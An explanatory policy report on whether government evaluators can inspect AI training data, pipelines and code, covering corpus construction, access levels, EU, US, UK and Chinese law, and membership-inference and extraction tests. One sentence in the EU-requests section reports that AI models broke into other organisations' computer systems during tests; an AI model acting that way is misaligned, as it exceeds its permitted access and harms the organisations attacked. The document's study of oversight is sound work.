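# Government evaluator access to AI training data, data pipelines and training code

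## What is access to training data and code, and how does it differ from testing a model?

Access to training data and code means permission to inspect the material a developer used to build an AI model, along with the programs that collected and cleaned that material and trained the model on it. Testing is narrower. An evaluator (a person or body outside the company that examines the model) gives the finished model questions or tasks and studies the answers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the two governments' model-testing bodies, mostly test models, and governments rarely get to see the data and code. NTIA's *Facilitate Appropriate Access to AI Systems For Evaluation* (2024), part of a report by a US Commerce Department agency, lists documentation, data, code and models as things that independent evaluators will sometimes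 need, subject to protections for intellectual property, privacy and security.

### The making of a language model, and the records it leaves

A language model learns to predict the next piece of a text from an enormous quantity of existing text, called its training corpus. Developers measure text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Developers of the leading commercial models publish little about how they assemble a corpus, so the best-documented cases are smaller open models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every step for a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, a US research institute. Commercial pipelines surely differ in detail, but the order of the steps is probably much the same.

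Developers first collect the data. The web portion of Olmo 3's corpus began as 104 snapshots from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, containing 252.6 billion documents in total. The team also crawled 238 million academic PDFs and took computer code, mathematics pages and Wikipedia from existing collections. This step produces the raw crawl and a list of sources with their dates.

The developer then filters the data. For Olmo 3's web pages, programs removed pages from addresses on a blocklist of spam and adult sites, documents that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repetition, and anything not in English. That removed 84.6% of the documents and left 38.8 billion. This step leaves two records, the filtered corpus and the filter, which consists of code, blocklists and thresholds. For example, one rule for the PDFs rejected any document that was more than 30% tables.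 The filter is a much smaller file than the corpus, but an evaluator who wants to know what a developer tried to keep out would look there first. Some filters are AI models. To find personal information in the PDFs, the team prompted Gemma 3, a Google model, to check the first page of each, so the record of that filter includes the prompt and the model version.

Deduplication removes copies. Ettinger and colleagues first deleted exact duplicates, which cut the number of web documents from 38.7 billion to 12.8 billion. They then deleted near-duplicates, such as the same article under two different page headers, and finally long passages that recurred across documents. This left 9.7 billion documents containing 36.5 terabytes of text, which fits on a few large hard drives. Storage is therefore a small obstacle to inspection at this scale, but no team of people could read a meaningful fraction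 of the text.

Mixing sets how much of each kind of data the model trains on. The Olmo team trained many tiny models on different blends of sources and topics, fitted a statistical model that predicts test scores from the blend, and chose the blend with the best predicted scores. From a pool of 9.31 trillion tokens they drew a mix of 5.93 trillion. Web pages fell from about 87% of the pool to 76% of the mix, while code grew from 137 billion tokens to 409 billion because the team repeated it. They also sorted web pages into 24 topics and 20 quality grades, and repeated the best pages up to seven times. The record of this step is a set of mixture weights, with six numbers for the main sources and a few hundred more for the topics and grades.

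Bigger models use more text, and some of it is synthetic rather than crawled from the web. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), Arcee trained Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens from a 20-trillion-token mix. An outside firm, DatologyAI, curated all of it and used AI models to write more than 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. In a case like this, an evaluator who asks the developer for its filter code may find that a contractor holds it. For the synthetic text, the evaluator would need the method used to generate it rather than a list of websites.

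Pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, runs the data mix through the model and adjusts its parameters (the numbers inside it) so that it gets better at predicting the next token. Pretraining and two shorter follow-on stages took about 47 of the 56 days that Ettinger and colleagues report for their 32-billion-parameter model. Pretraining leaves a run configuration, which lists settings such as the model's size and how fast it learns, as well as logs and checkpoints (copies of the model saved along the way). The settings are short enough that the *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) prints an open model's training configuration in one table and its data mixtures in another.

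*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) provides the fullest published record of a training run. The release includes the whole pretraining dataset, the code, a checkpoint for every 100 steps, and the random seed that fixes the order of the documents. An evaluator who knows that order can work out which documents the model saw just before a given checkpoint. Most releases record the run less exactly. For example, the Olmo team's published data mixes are reconstructions of what its runs sampled, and its 32-billion-parameter model stopped training after 5.5 trillion tokens, before it had seen all of the published mix.

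The training stages that follow pretraining are together called post-training, and they shape the model's behaviour. In fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples of good answers, and often from pairs in which one answer is better than the other. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) estimates two open datasets of these kinds at 0.65 and 0.53 billion tokens, each around a ten-thousandth of Olmo 3's pretraining mix. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program called the reward code scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) describes a simple program for mathematics that takes the last boxed expression in the model's answer, compares it with the answer key, and returns 1 or 0. The task sets can also be small. The experiments in *Soft-SVeRL* (2026)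 used 56,339 prompts. Commercial reward code is presumably longer and messier, particularly where another model does the scoring.

The corpus makes up nearly all of the bytes, but many of the developer's decisions are in files small enough for a person to read, such as the filter code, the mixture weights and the reward code. A request for "the training data" that leaves out these files would miss those decisions.

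### Black-box, white-box and outside-the-box access

The usual terms for types of access come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). Black-box access lets an evaluator design inputs, send them to the system and analyse the outputs. White-box access also lets the evaluator fine-tune the model and inspect its weights (the parameters) and activations (the numbers it computes while processing an input). Grey-box access covers the many levels between the two. Outside-the-box access covers information about the model and its development, including training data, source code, documentation, training settings and the developer's internal test results.

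The black, grey and white levels are cumulative, but *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside-the-box access is separate from them. An evaluator could have all of a model's weights and still be unable to read its training data. Sources define these categories differently. *Frontier AI Auditing* counts custom fine-tuning as outside-the-box access, Casper and colleagues count it as white-box, and other authors extend "white-box" to source code. A company's announcement that it gave a government white-box access therefore may not make clear which files the evaluators opened.

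Casper and colleagues give three reasons to want outside-the-box access. First, it helps evaluators design better tests. Fine-tuning a model properly, for instance, takes code and settings that the developer may have spent months getting right, and evaluators who can borrow them don't have to start from scratch. Evaluators who have read the developer's own test results can also focus their limited time on whatever the developer did not test. Second, it gives evaluators clues to problems. If the people who rated a model's answers during training came from an unrepresentative group, evaluators know which social biases to look for. Third, it lets evaluators trace a known problem to its cause in a dataset or a design decision, which matters for repairing the problem and deciding who is responsible.

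Casper and colleagues make a persuasive case, but they support it with argument and examples from earlier research. They did not compare audits run with and without the data.

Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, consider an auditor who could see the training data, the training procedure, the untrained architecture or the trained model. They conclude that the auditor needs at least black-box access to the trained model, because only the trained model is the actual system. The same data can produce models that differ in accuracy, fairness and robustness, depending on the architecture, the settings and the learning method. The same training procedure can also produce different models. An evaluator who has read only the corpus and the code therefore cannot say conclusively how the trained model behaves. Black-box testing, which Cen and Alur liken to crash-testing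 a car, also exposes few of the developer's secrets and lets an evaluator reuse one test on many systems.

They acknowledge that testing outputs alone cannot establish what developers intended or whether they followed good practice, and much of US law takes intent into account. As an example of what examining training procedures might catch, they cite Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave emoji reactions five times the weight of a "like" when ranking posts. The company's data scientists later found that posts drawing the angry reaction were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. Anyone reading the objective function (the formula the system optimises) would have seen the fivefold weight and might have asked the company to justify it.

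The two papers are compatible despite their titles, because the same level of access can be both a "necessary minimum" and "insufficient". They differ on how much more access to add. Cen and Alur think that full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary, because an auditing procedure that has to scale cannot be tailored to each system. This argument is strong for thousands of hiring tools, but weaker for a government body that examines a handful of frontier models and can tailor its procedure to each one.

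Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, varied three resources and recorded how well a simulated audit performed. Their results bear on the choice between black-box and white-box testing, but they did not vary access to training data, so its value remains unmeasured. "Data" in the study means the number of queries the auditor makes to the model or, for lie detection, the number of transcripts available. For estimating whether a simple classifier treats two groups differently, extra data mostly helped more than deeper access to the model's internals. For detecting lies by language models, the pattern reversed. Using 100 transcripts plus one internal layer of the model scored 0.92, while using 3,000 transcripts without any internal layers scored 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They suggest that the framework could include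 access to training data as a further resource.

### Four depths of access to the data

"Access to the training data" can mean anything from reading a paragraph in a report to holding a full copy of the data. *What Carries Forward?* (2026), a study of what developers disclose about pretraining, separately considers the data's size, its composition, whether a third party can access it directly, and whether it can be rebuilt. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort disclosure to evaluators into levels that run from a list of excluded topics to full composition figures and controlled querying. For a government evaluator, it is useful to distinguish four depths of access: reading a written summary, studying a detailed breakdown, running searches, and working on a full copy.

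For example, a developer might tell a government evaluator that it removed virology protocols (step-by-step laboratory instructions for growing or altering viruses) from its training data. The evaluator then needs to check whether it did.

With a written summary, the evaluator learns that the developer has such a policy and perhaps which websites it excluded. The evaluator can then aim some tests at virology and later hold the developer to what it wrote, but cannot tell whether the filter worked or whether "removed" refers to a hundred pages or a million.

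A detailed breakdown would add the filter's rules, the number of documents it rejected, the sources it ran on and an estimate of what it missed. Charnock and colleagues include that estimate in their middle level. In Olmo 3's pipeline, web pages and academic PDFs passed through separate filters, and PDFs made up 13.6% of the final mix. If our imaginary developer worked the same way and ran its virology filter only on web pages, it skipped the scientific papers, where one would most expect to find protocols, and the evaluator could see this from the breakdown alone. The breakdown would also show whether the filter ran on material added during fine-tuning. Developers can sometimes provide a breakdown of data they can't copy for an evaluator. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) promises exact accounts for every source, although one of them is a commercially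 licensed archive. The weakness of a breakdown is that all its figures come from the developer.

With the right to run searches, an evaluator can choose what to look for. *Who Put the I in AI?* used a ready-made index to count exact phrases in two open corpora, the Pile (roughly 383 billion tokens) and Dolma (roughly 2.6 trillion). An evaluator could search for distinctive sentences from published virology protocols in the same way. Finding one in the final mix would show that the developer's claim is false as stated. A search with no matches would be only weak evidence for the claim, because exact search misses translations, paraphrases and badly scanned text. The researchers had to search for each phrase with and without a capital letter, and with both straight and curly apostrophes. They also warn that their version of Dolma was only a stand-in for the mixture that the model in question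 was trained on. An evaluator should likewise ask whether the index covers the raw crawl, the filtered pool or the final mix used for training.

An evaluator with a full copy of the training data doesn't have to depend on well-chosen phrases. Some open developers already offer a copy to everybody. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a release in which anyone can download all the training datasets. The evaluator can then run their own classifier over every document in every language, have virologists read samples of what it flags and what it passes, and estimate how many protocols remain, with a margin of error. But a copy of the final corpus contains only what survived filtering. To judge what the filter removed, and whether it removed any virology at all, the evaluator also needs the documents from before filtering. Even if the corpus contains no protocols, a model trained on it might be able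 to piece one together from textbooks and ordinary papers, and the evaluator has to test the model to find out.

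## Which governments can obtain it today?

No AI law now in force in the European Union, the United States or the United Kingdom clearly entitles the government to inspect the training data of a frontier general-purpose model. The EU comes closest. Since August 2026 it has had the power to demand documents about the data, and source code when it evaluates a model, but whether it can demand the data itself is legally unsettled. CAISI and UK AISI depend on what companies agree to show them, which so far has been models. China requires companies to explain their training data to inspectors. Data protection authorities have separate powers under privacy law.

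### Documents that the EU can demand

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose AI models, such as GPT or Claude, which can do many kinds of task and which other companies build into their own products. It classes the most advanced as having "systemic risk" and places extra duties on their providers. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises all general-purpose models. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties took effect, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope*.

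The European Commission's text of *Article 53* of the EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on each model, including how they trained and tested it, and to give it to the AI Office on request. Annex XI sets the minimum contents. For training data, developers must describe the type and provenance of the data and how they obtained, selected, cleaned and filtered them. National authorities can also obtain the documentation by requesting it through the AI Office, according to the Commission's *General FAQ* on general-purpose models. Developers who release a model under an open-source licence and publish its weights are exempt, unless the model has systemic risk.

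The AI Office could obtain a description of the filter from the imaginary developer who claims to have removed virology protocols, and perhaps a count of the documents the filter rejected. That is more than a written summary but possibly less than a detailed breakdown, depending on how much detail the AI Office insists on.

If the documentation is not detailed enough, the Commission can send a formal request for information. *Article 91* lets it request both the documentation and "any additional information that is necessary for the purpose of assessing compliance". The request must state its purpose and set a deadline. According to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings, the maximum fine for ignoring a request or answering it inaccurately is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

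By requesting "additional information" under Article 91, the Commission can probably get answers about the data, including the results of searches it chose itself, though the developer would still run those searches. Developers of systemic-risk models have a legal duty to address the risk of biological incidents. If our developer relies on its virology filter to meet that duty, the Commission could reasonably argue that it needs the filter's error rate, or the results of a search over the final data mix, to check compliance. A demand for the whole corpus would be much harder to justify, because the Commission would have to show that it needed all of it for a particular check.

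### The public summary of training data

Article 53 also requires every developer of a general-purpose model, open-source or not, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of its training content using a template from the AI Office. Developers must list the websites that supplied the most data, as the law firm Pinsent Masons explained. *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency*, a critique by the digital-policy group Open Future, objects that the template lets developers give broad ranges when it should require exact figures on the size, composition and provenance of the datasets.

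The summary is meant largely to help copyright holders work out whether a developer used their material. An evaluator could not determine from it, or from any written summary, whether a virology filter worked. But it is the only one of these documents that anyone can read without asking the developer or the Commission.

The leading developers ignored the requirement for most of its first year. In March, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) reported in *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* that they could find no summaries from OpenAI, Google or xAI. They graded five summaries from other developers and failed only Microsoft's, for its Phi model. They argued that well-funded laboratories could produce summaries because small teams had done so. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* that an AI Office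 official complained the same month that larger developers were hesitant to share information, including the summary. The Commission could not yet fine developers for failing to comply.

Most of the best-known developers have since published a summary. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker that builds on the same researchers' grading method, has found 80 summaries and graded 64 of them for transparency and usefulness. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness. Anthropic's for Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 got a C and a D+, Google's for Gemini 3 Pro got a C+ and a C, and DeepSeek's for DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ on both. By contrast, the developer Pleias got an A+ on both for its Baguettotron and Monad models, and the first version of Apertus got an A and an A+.

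The grades reflect AIAL's own method, and a D+ doesn't mean that a company broke the law. But the change since March suggests that the prospect of fines led companies to publish summaries, though not good ones. AIAL also couldn't find summaries for 46 models that need one according to its preliminary analysis, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.6. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to publish summaries for models that they put on the market before August 2025, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* on the template. If they can't recover some of the information about these older models without disproportionate effort, they have to identify and justify the gap.

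### Source code, and perhaps the data

The Commission can also examine a model for itself. The European Commission's text of *Article 92* lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model when the answers to an information request are not enough to judge compliance. It can also do so to investigate systemic risks, in particular after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. For either purpose, the Commission may request access to the model "through APIs or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". (An API is an interface through which software sends a model inputs and receives its outputs.)

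On 20 July 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) set out detailed rules on access, which may include source code, model weights, the infrastructure that hosts the model, "internal access", and the ability to inspect and change the system's state while it runs. The Commission can ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also require the developer to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators looked at, to the extent needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality. The Commission may appoint outside experts to do the work, but it must first consider any contracts they have had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months.

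That list does not mention training datasets, but a lawyer for the Commission could still argue that it is entitled to them. The list is open-ended, and some employees at any developer can open the corpus, so "all levels of access granted to employees" might cover it. The regulation also entitles the Commission to every element of the model that it needs for the evaluation.

The argument against is probably stronger. Article 92 grants access to a model, and a model does not contain its training data in any form that an evaluator could read or search. A regulation that implements the article can't give the Commission more access than the article does. The Act also explicitly mentions "data sets" where it gives authorities access to them, in its rules for a different class of AI.

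The European Commission's text of *Article 74* sets these rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. National product safety authorities get full access to such a system's training, validation and testing datasets, remotely if appropriate, as far as their tasks require it. They get the source code only on a reasoned request, and only if they need it to judge whether the system conforms to the rules and tests and audits based on the data and documents have proved insufficient. An authority investigating a hiring tool therefore has to start with the data before it can get the code. For GPT-6 Astra, an authority has an explicit claim to the source code but only a debatable claim to the data. Presumably the drafters expected high-risk systems to be fairly small programs with fairly small datasets.

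Article 92 leaves unclear whether "source code" means only the code that runs the model or also covers the filters, the training programs and the reward code. But the AI Office may use an evaluation to check duties that concern how the developer trained the model, and it would be odd if it could read the code that runs the model for that purpose but not the training code. A request for training code therefore looks easier to defend than a request for the corpus.

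An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, has since given the AI Office a possible indirect route to access. Under the new Article 75a, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office can itself use the Article 74 powers to access datasets and source code for AI systems it supervises. According to Mondaq, these are systems that a developer builds on its own general-purpose model, plus systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. During an inspection, officials may enter business premises in the EU, examine data, take copies and seal records. The AI Office can also order a company to keep any data it considers necessary to check compliance, which would help an evaluator who arrives a year or two after training.

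If a company sold a high-risk hiring tool built on its own frontier model, the AI Office could argue that the pretraining corpus was among the datasets "used for the development" of that tool and ask to see it. The argument has some merit, but the company would reply that nobody needs trillions of tokens of web text to judge a hiring tool. The Omnibus also postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, which would give the company time to prepare its reply. Some high-risk systems, including those for law enforcement and border management, fall outside the AI Office's exclusive competence, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. The right to enter premises applies only within the EU, and the leading developers probably keep most of their training data elsewhere.

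### What the Commission has asked for so far

The Commission used its new powers within a month. Mondaq dates the first formal requests to 29 August 2026. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that the Commission confirmed them on 1 September without naming the recipients.

The requests came in two sets. One covered safety and security, including independent evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It followed a summer in which models from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into other organisations' computer systems during tests. The other set concerned training data. According to Mondaq, it went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training data nor joined the AI Office's informal talks on compliance, and it asked for that summary and an explanation of how they comply with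 copyright law. Press reports also give the figure of more than 30, but don't separate the two sets. A later wire report, cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*, named OpenAI and Anthropic as recipients in connection with these break-ins.

By 11 October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026). The news site stressed that the requests do not establish any violation. The first time the EU used its legal powers to ask about training data, it requested a document that companies were already legally required to publish. That was a sensible place to start, but it leaves the harder questions about Articles 91 and 92 unanswered.

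The Commission's other preparations concern models. It is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced ones and is in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission had trouble getting access even to models. In the spring of 2026 it met with Anthropic four or five times about Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, but did not get access. OpenAI, by contrast, volunteered access to its GPT-5.5 Cyber. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that UK AISI was the only European authority that had tested Mythos directly.

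### Access by agreement

UK AISI obtained its access through developers' voluntary cooperation. No statute obliges a company to show the institute a model, let alone its training data, so each developer decides what to offer and for how long. Charnock and colleagues report that UK AISI and Apollo, a private evaluator, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Searching a training corpus properly takes longer than that, so a developer could grant full access to the data for five days and still reveal very little.

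The EU's written standard for this kind of cooperation is its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, which independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. Developers can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, and signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral. As Charnock and colleagues describe it, signatories must give external evaluators "appropriate" access to the model and information about it, as well as enough time, which is at least 20 business days for most evaluations. "Appropriate" can mean best practice, the state of the art, or something more innovative, but the Code does not define these terms.

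Charnock and colleagues match their levels of disclosure to these three standards. A developer can follow best practice by describing its data in outline. Evaluators can query the datasets only at the "more innovative" level, which also gives them white-box access to the model. On this reading, a developer could sign the Code and follow it in good faith without ever letting an evaluator query its datasets. This is the researchers' interpretation, not the Commission's.

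American access also rests on agreements. OpenAI and Anthropic have submitted models to CAISI since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined them in 2026, as The Next Web reported in *Five AI labs now let the US government test their models*. CAISI has completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards so that evaluators can test for abilities such as automating cyberattacks. The agreements, as reported, cover pre-release model testing but not training data or training code. Companies can withdraw at any time, and CAISI cannot compel disclosure or block a release.

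### Two bills in Congress

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), S. 2938, would go further than anything in the EU's Act. The bill, from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, would set up a testing programme in the Department of Energy for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to give the Secretary of Energy, on request, whatever the programme needs, which may include the system's underlying code, training data, weights and detailed information about training. A company that refused could not deploy the system and would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

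The bill removes the doubt about whether "access to a model" includes the data. It provides for classified testing, but has no section on how the department would store the data, who could read it, or how the developer's trade secrets would be protected. The Senate referred the bill to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation on 29 September 2025, the day it was introduced, and it has not become law.

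The FRONTIER Act, a newer bipartisan bill that also has not become law, would use private inspectors instead. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced it in the House with four colleagues on 23 July 2026 (Office of Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Its strictest duties would apply to developers with revenues above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an independent verifier, licensed by a new Commerce Department official, to judge continually whether the company was keeping catastrophic risks at an acceptable level.

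These verifiers would have access to "unredacted materials, records, and assessments at any time", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Lori Trahan's office. The summary does not list training data or code among the materials. A verifier who had to judge whether a data filter reduced the risk of biological weapons would have a good argument for seeing the filter and some of the data it let through, and the threat of a fine of up to $1 million per violation per day would strengthen the verifier's position. A company might answer that "records" means documents about the training data, not the data itself. The Commerce Department would write rules for verifiers, which could settle the question.

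Even on the generous reading, the government would see little of this. The verifier works for the developer and must notify the Secretary of Commerce only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, in which case it has 72 hours to do so. Otherwise, officials would rely on redacted audit reports and incident reports. The arrangement keeps trade secrets from the government, which may make the bill easier to pass, but it depends on the independence of verifiers whom the developers hire. The drafters evidently worried about this, since the bill would have Congress's audit agency report on it every year. The bill would also override closely related state laws on catastrophic risk, such as California's SB 53, and bar states from adding their own auditing duties in that area.

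### China

China is the only major jurisdiction with a rule in force that explicitly requires companies to explain their training data to inspectors. Its 2023 interim measures on generative AI services apply to services that companies offer to the public in China. When regulators inspect a company, it must explain the sources, size and types of its training data and the rules its annotators followed. It must also give the inspectors any technical and data support they need. The duty to explain appears to require only a description of the data, but officials could read the duty of support as requiring access to the data itself, and companies in China have less room than American ones to contest an official's reading. The measures serve content control as well as safety, so an inspector may be looking for politically forbidden text rather than virology protocols.

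The table sets out the legal position beside what governments are publicly known to have done with it.

| Body | Legal basis | What it may demand | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, information requests | AI Act, Articles 53 and 91 | Technical documentation, and further information needed to check compliance | First requests in late August 2026; replies under review in October |
| EU AI Office, evaluations | Article 92 and Implementing Regulation 2026/1755 | Access to the model, including weights and source code; datasets not listed | No evaluation publicly known |
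| National authorities, and the AI Office for systems it supervises | Articles 74 and 75a | Full datasets of high-risk systems; source code as a last resort | Little scope until the high-risk rules start in December 2027 |
| CAISI (US) | Voluntary agreements with five companies | Nothing; companies offer models before release | More than 40 evaluations of models |
| US Department of Energy | S. 2938, a bill | Training data, underlying code and weights | None; not law |
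| Licensed private verifiers (US) | FRONTIER Act, a bill | Unredacted materials and records; training data and code not named in the summary | None; not law |
| UK AISI | Voluntary arrangements | Nothing; companies offer models | Tests of models including Claude Mythos Preview |
| Chinese regulators | 2023 interim measures on generative AI services | An explanation of the training data, with technical and data support | Hard to establish from outside China |

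## Can the model alone show what it was trained on?

A model alone can show only a limited amount about its training data. If it reproduces a long passage word for word, the passage was almost certainly in the training data. But models can reproduce only a small part of that data, and the statistical tests outsiders can use for the rest often do little better than guessing. A model also contains no record of where a text came from or whether the developer paid for it. Governments mostly get access to models, so much of what they would gain from seeing the data is the information they can't get from a model.

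### Guessing membership from the model's predictions

Membership inference uses only the model to test statistically whether a particular text was in its training corpus. For example, an evaluator with a published virology protocol might want to know whether our imaginary developer trained on it despite claiming to have removed such protocols.

The evaluator first runs the protocol through the model and measures the loss, which is the average of −log(p) over all the tokens, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Training lowers the loss on texts in the corpus, so a low loss is some evidence that the protocol was in it. To calculate the loss, the evaluator needs the model's token probabilities, which commercial interfaces often don't provide.

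The next step is calibration, because a low loss may only mean that the text is easy to predict, as a page of standard safety warnings would be for any model. One correction, which takes little compute, compares the loss with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text, since predictable text shrinks more. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) describes a correction that takes much more compute. The evaluator trains many reference models, some with the protocol in their data and some without, and records the loss of each. If the real model's loss is four times as common among reference models trained on the protocol as among the others, the score is 4.

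Finally, the evaluator sets a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more members (texts that were in the corpus) but flags more non-members. Researchers often summarise this trade-off with the AUC, the chance that a random member scores higher than a random non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1.

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, tried the compute-intensive version at the largest scale so far. They trained over 4,000 small language models and used 128 reference models for each test. With the usual single pass over the training data, the AUC stayed below 0.7, at 0.699 for a model with 85 million parameters and 0.553 for one with a billion. Repeating the data made training texts easier to detect, and the AUC for a 140-million-parameter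 model rose to 0.797 after ten passes. The pages that Olmo 3's developers repeated up to seven times are therefore probably easier to detect than the rest of its corpus. Many verdicts on single texts were close to random, and could reverse if the researchers changed the random order of the training data.

No government will train 128 copies of a frontier model, so evaluators would have to use cheaper tests. *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compared 18 of them on OLMo 2 models of up to 32 billion parameters, whose training corpus is public. It matched texts the models were trained on with texts they weren't, by vocabulary and, where possible, by quality and date, so that a test could not succeed by detecting some unrelated difference. The best tests averaged an AUC of 0.68. One of these, the simple compression method, scored only 0.59 on pretraining data and did best on curated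 maths problems.

Some earlier studies reported AUCs of around 0.8, but they typically used old texts as members and texts from after the model's training as non-members. According to *Excess Separability* (2026), a classifier that never queries the model can also score highly on such a split by telling old text from new. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, AUCs changed by as much as 0.42.

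Fine-tuning data can be much easier to detect. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Fine-Tuned Autoregressive Language Models* (Ilić, Stanojević and Cvejoski, 2026) identified 66.3% of the texts used to fine-tune GPT-2, a small model from 2019, on Wikipedia articles, while wrongly flagging 1% of texts that weren't used. With a 7-billion-parameter model and news articles, it identified 46.7%. Each test used a single dataset and a fairly small model. On OLMo 2's full post-training, which mixes many datasets, the compression method averaged 0.67. I expect a commercial model's post-training to look more like OLMo 2's, though nobody outside the companies has been able to check.

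### Rare members and unknown error rates

Even a test that beats guessing can be useless when few of the candidate texts were in the training corpus. Suppose an evaluator has 10,000 texts, 1% of which were in the corpus, and a test that flags 60% of those and 40% of the rest. It would flag 60 of the 100 texts that were in the corpus and 3,960 of the 9,900 that were not. Only 60 of its 4,020 flags, about 1.5%, would be correct.

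A stricter threshold still produces many false positives. Of the 1,000 texts that Hayes and colleagues flagged most strongly in one experiment, 713 were members of the training set and 287 were not. Members made up half of their pool. If they had made up 1%, only about 2.4% of the texts flagged at the same threshold would have been members. With the GPT-2 result for fine-tuning data, the figure would be about 40%. An evaluator could use a result like that to decide where to look, but not to accuse anyone.

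These calculations assume that the evaluator knows how often the test flags documents that weren't in the training data. Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* that an outsider can't know this for a commercial model. The evaluator would need to measure how often the test would flag this protocol if the developer had trained the same model without it. That would require retraining the model repeatedly on a corpus the evaluator hasn't seen.

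Instead of retraining a model, evaluators can compare the document being tested with texts written after the model was trained. Those texts cannot have been in the training data, but they differ from older texts in other ways. Unpublished drafts of the document are a closer match. However, once a document is published, other people quote and discuss it, so a model might predict it better than its drafts without having trained on the document itself.

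Zhao, Qian and colleagues say their method in *Membership Inference Attacks with False Discovery Rate Control* (2025) can be added to existing tests and guarantees a limit on the share of flagged texts that were not in the training data. I doubt that this answers the objection, because the guarantee presumably requires similar texts that are known not to have been in the training data, and outsiders have trouble finding those.

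*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) finds that tests often flag texts that merely resemble one in the training data, and describes how a company accused in court could use this to discredit an auditor. The mistake matters less for hazardous content. If the test flags our protocol because the model trained on a review article that reproduces it, the model has still trained on the instructions.

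Zhang and colleagues do accept membership tests on text that someone marked in advance. For example, a news site could add a random nine-digit number to each article before any developer collects it. An evaluator could later compare the model's loss on the real number with its loss on every other nine-digit number. If the model never trained on the article, the real number has a one-in-a-billion chance of having the lowest loss. A government could mark its own test questions this way, but it is too late to mark a protocol published ten years ago.

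### Getting the model to recite

Extraction means getting a model to reproduce text from its training corpus, and Zhang and colleagues accept this as proof too. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured it for 200 books and 14 models with published weights. They moved through each book in small steps, gave the model 50 tokens at a time, and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. Reaching that threshold requires a high average probability per token, since even a model that gave every correct token a 90% probability would produce all 50 only about 0.5% of the time.

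Most of the models had memorised little of most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised nearly all of *1984* and of the first Harry Potter book. The researchers used the model to generate an almost perfect copy of the whole Harry Potter book from only its first few words.

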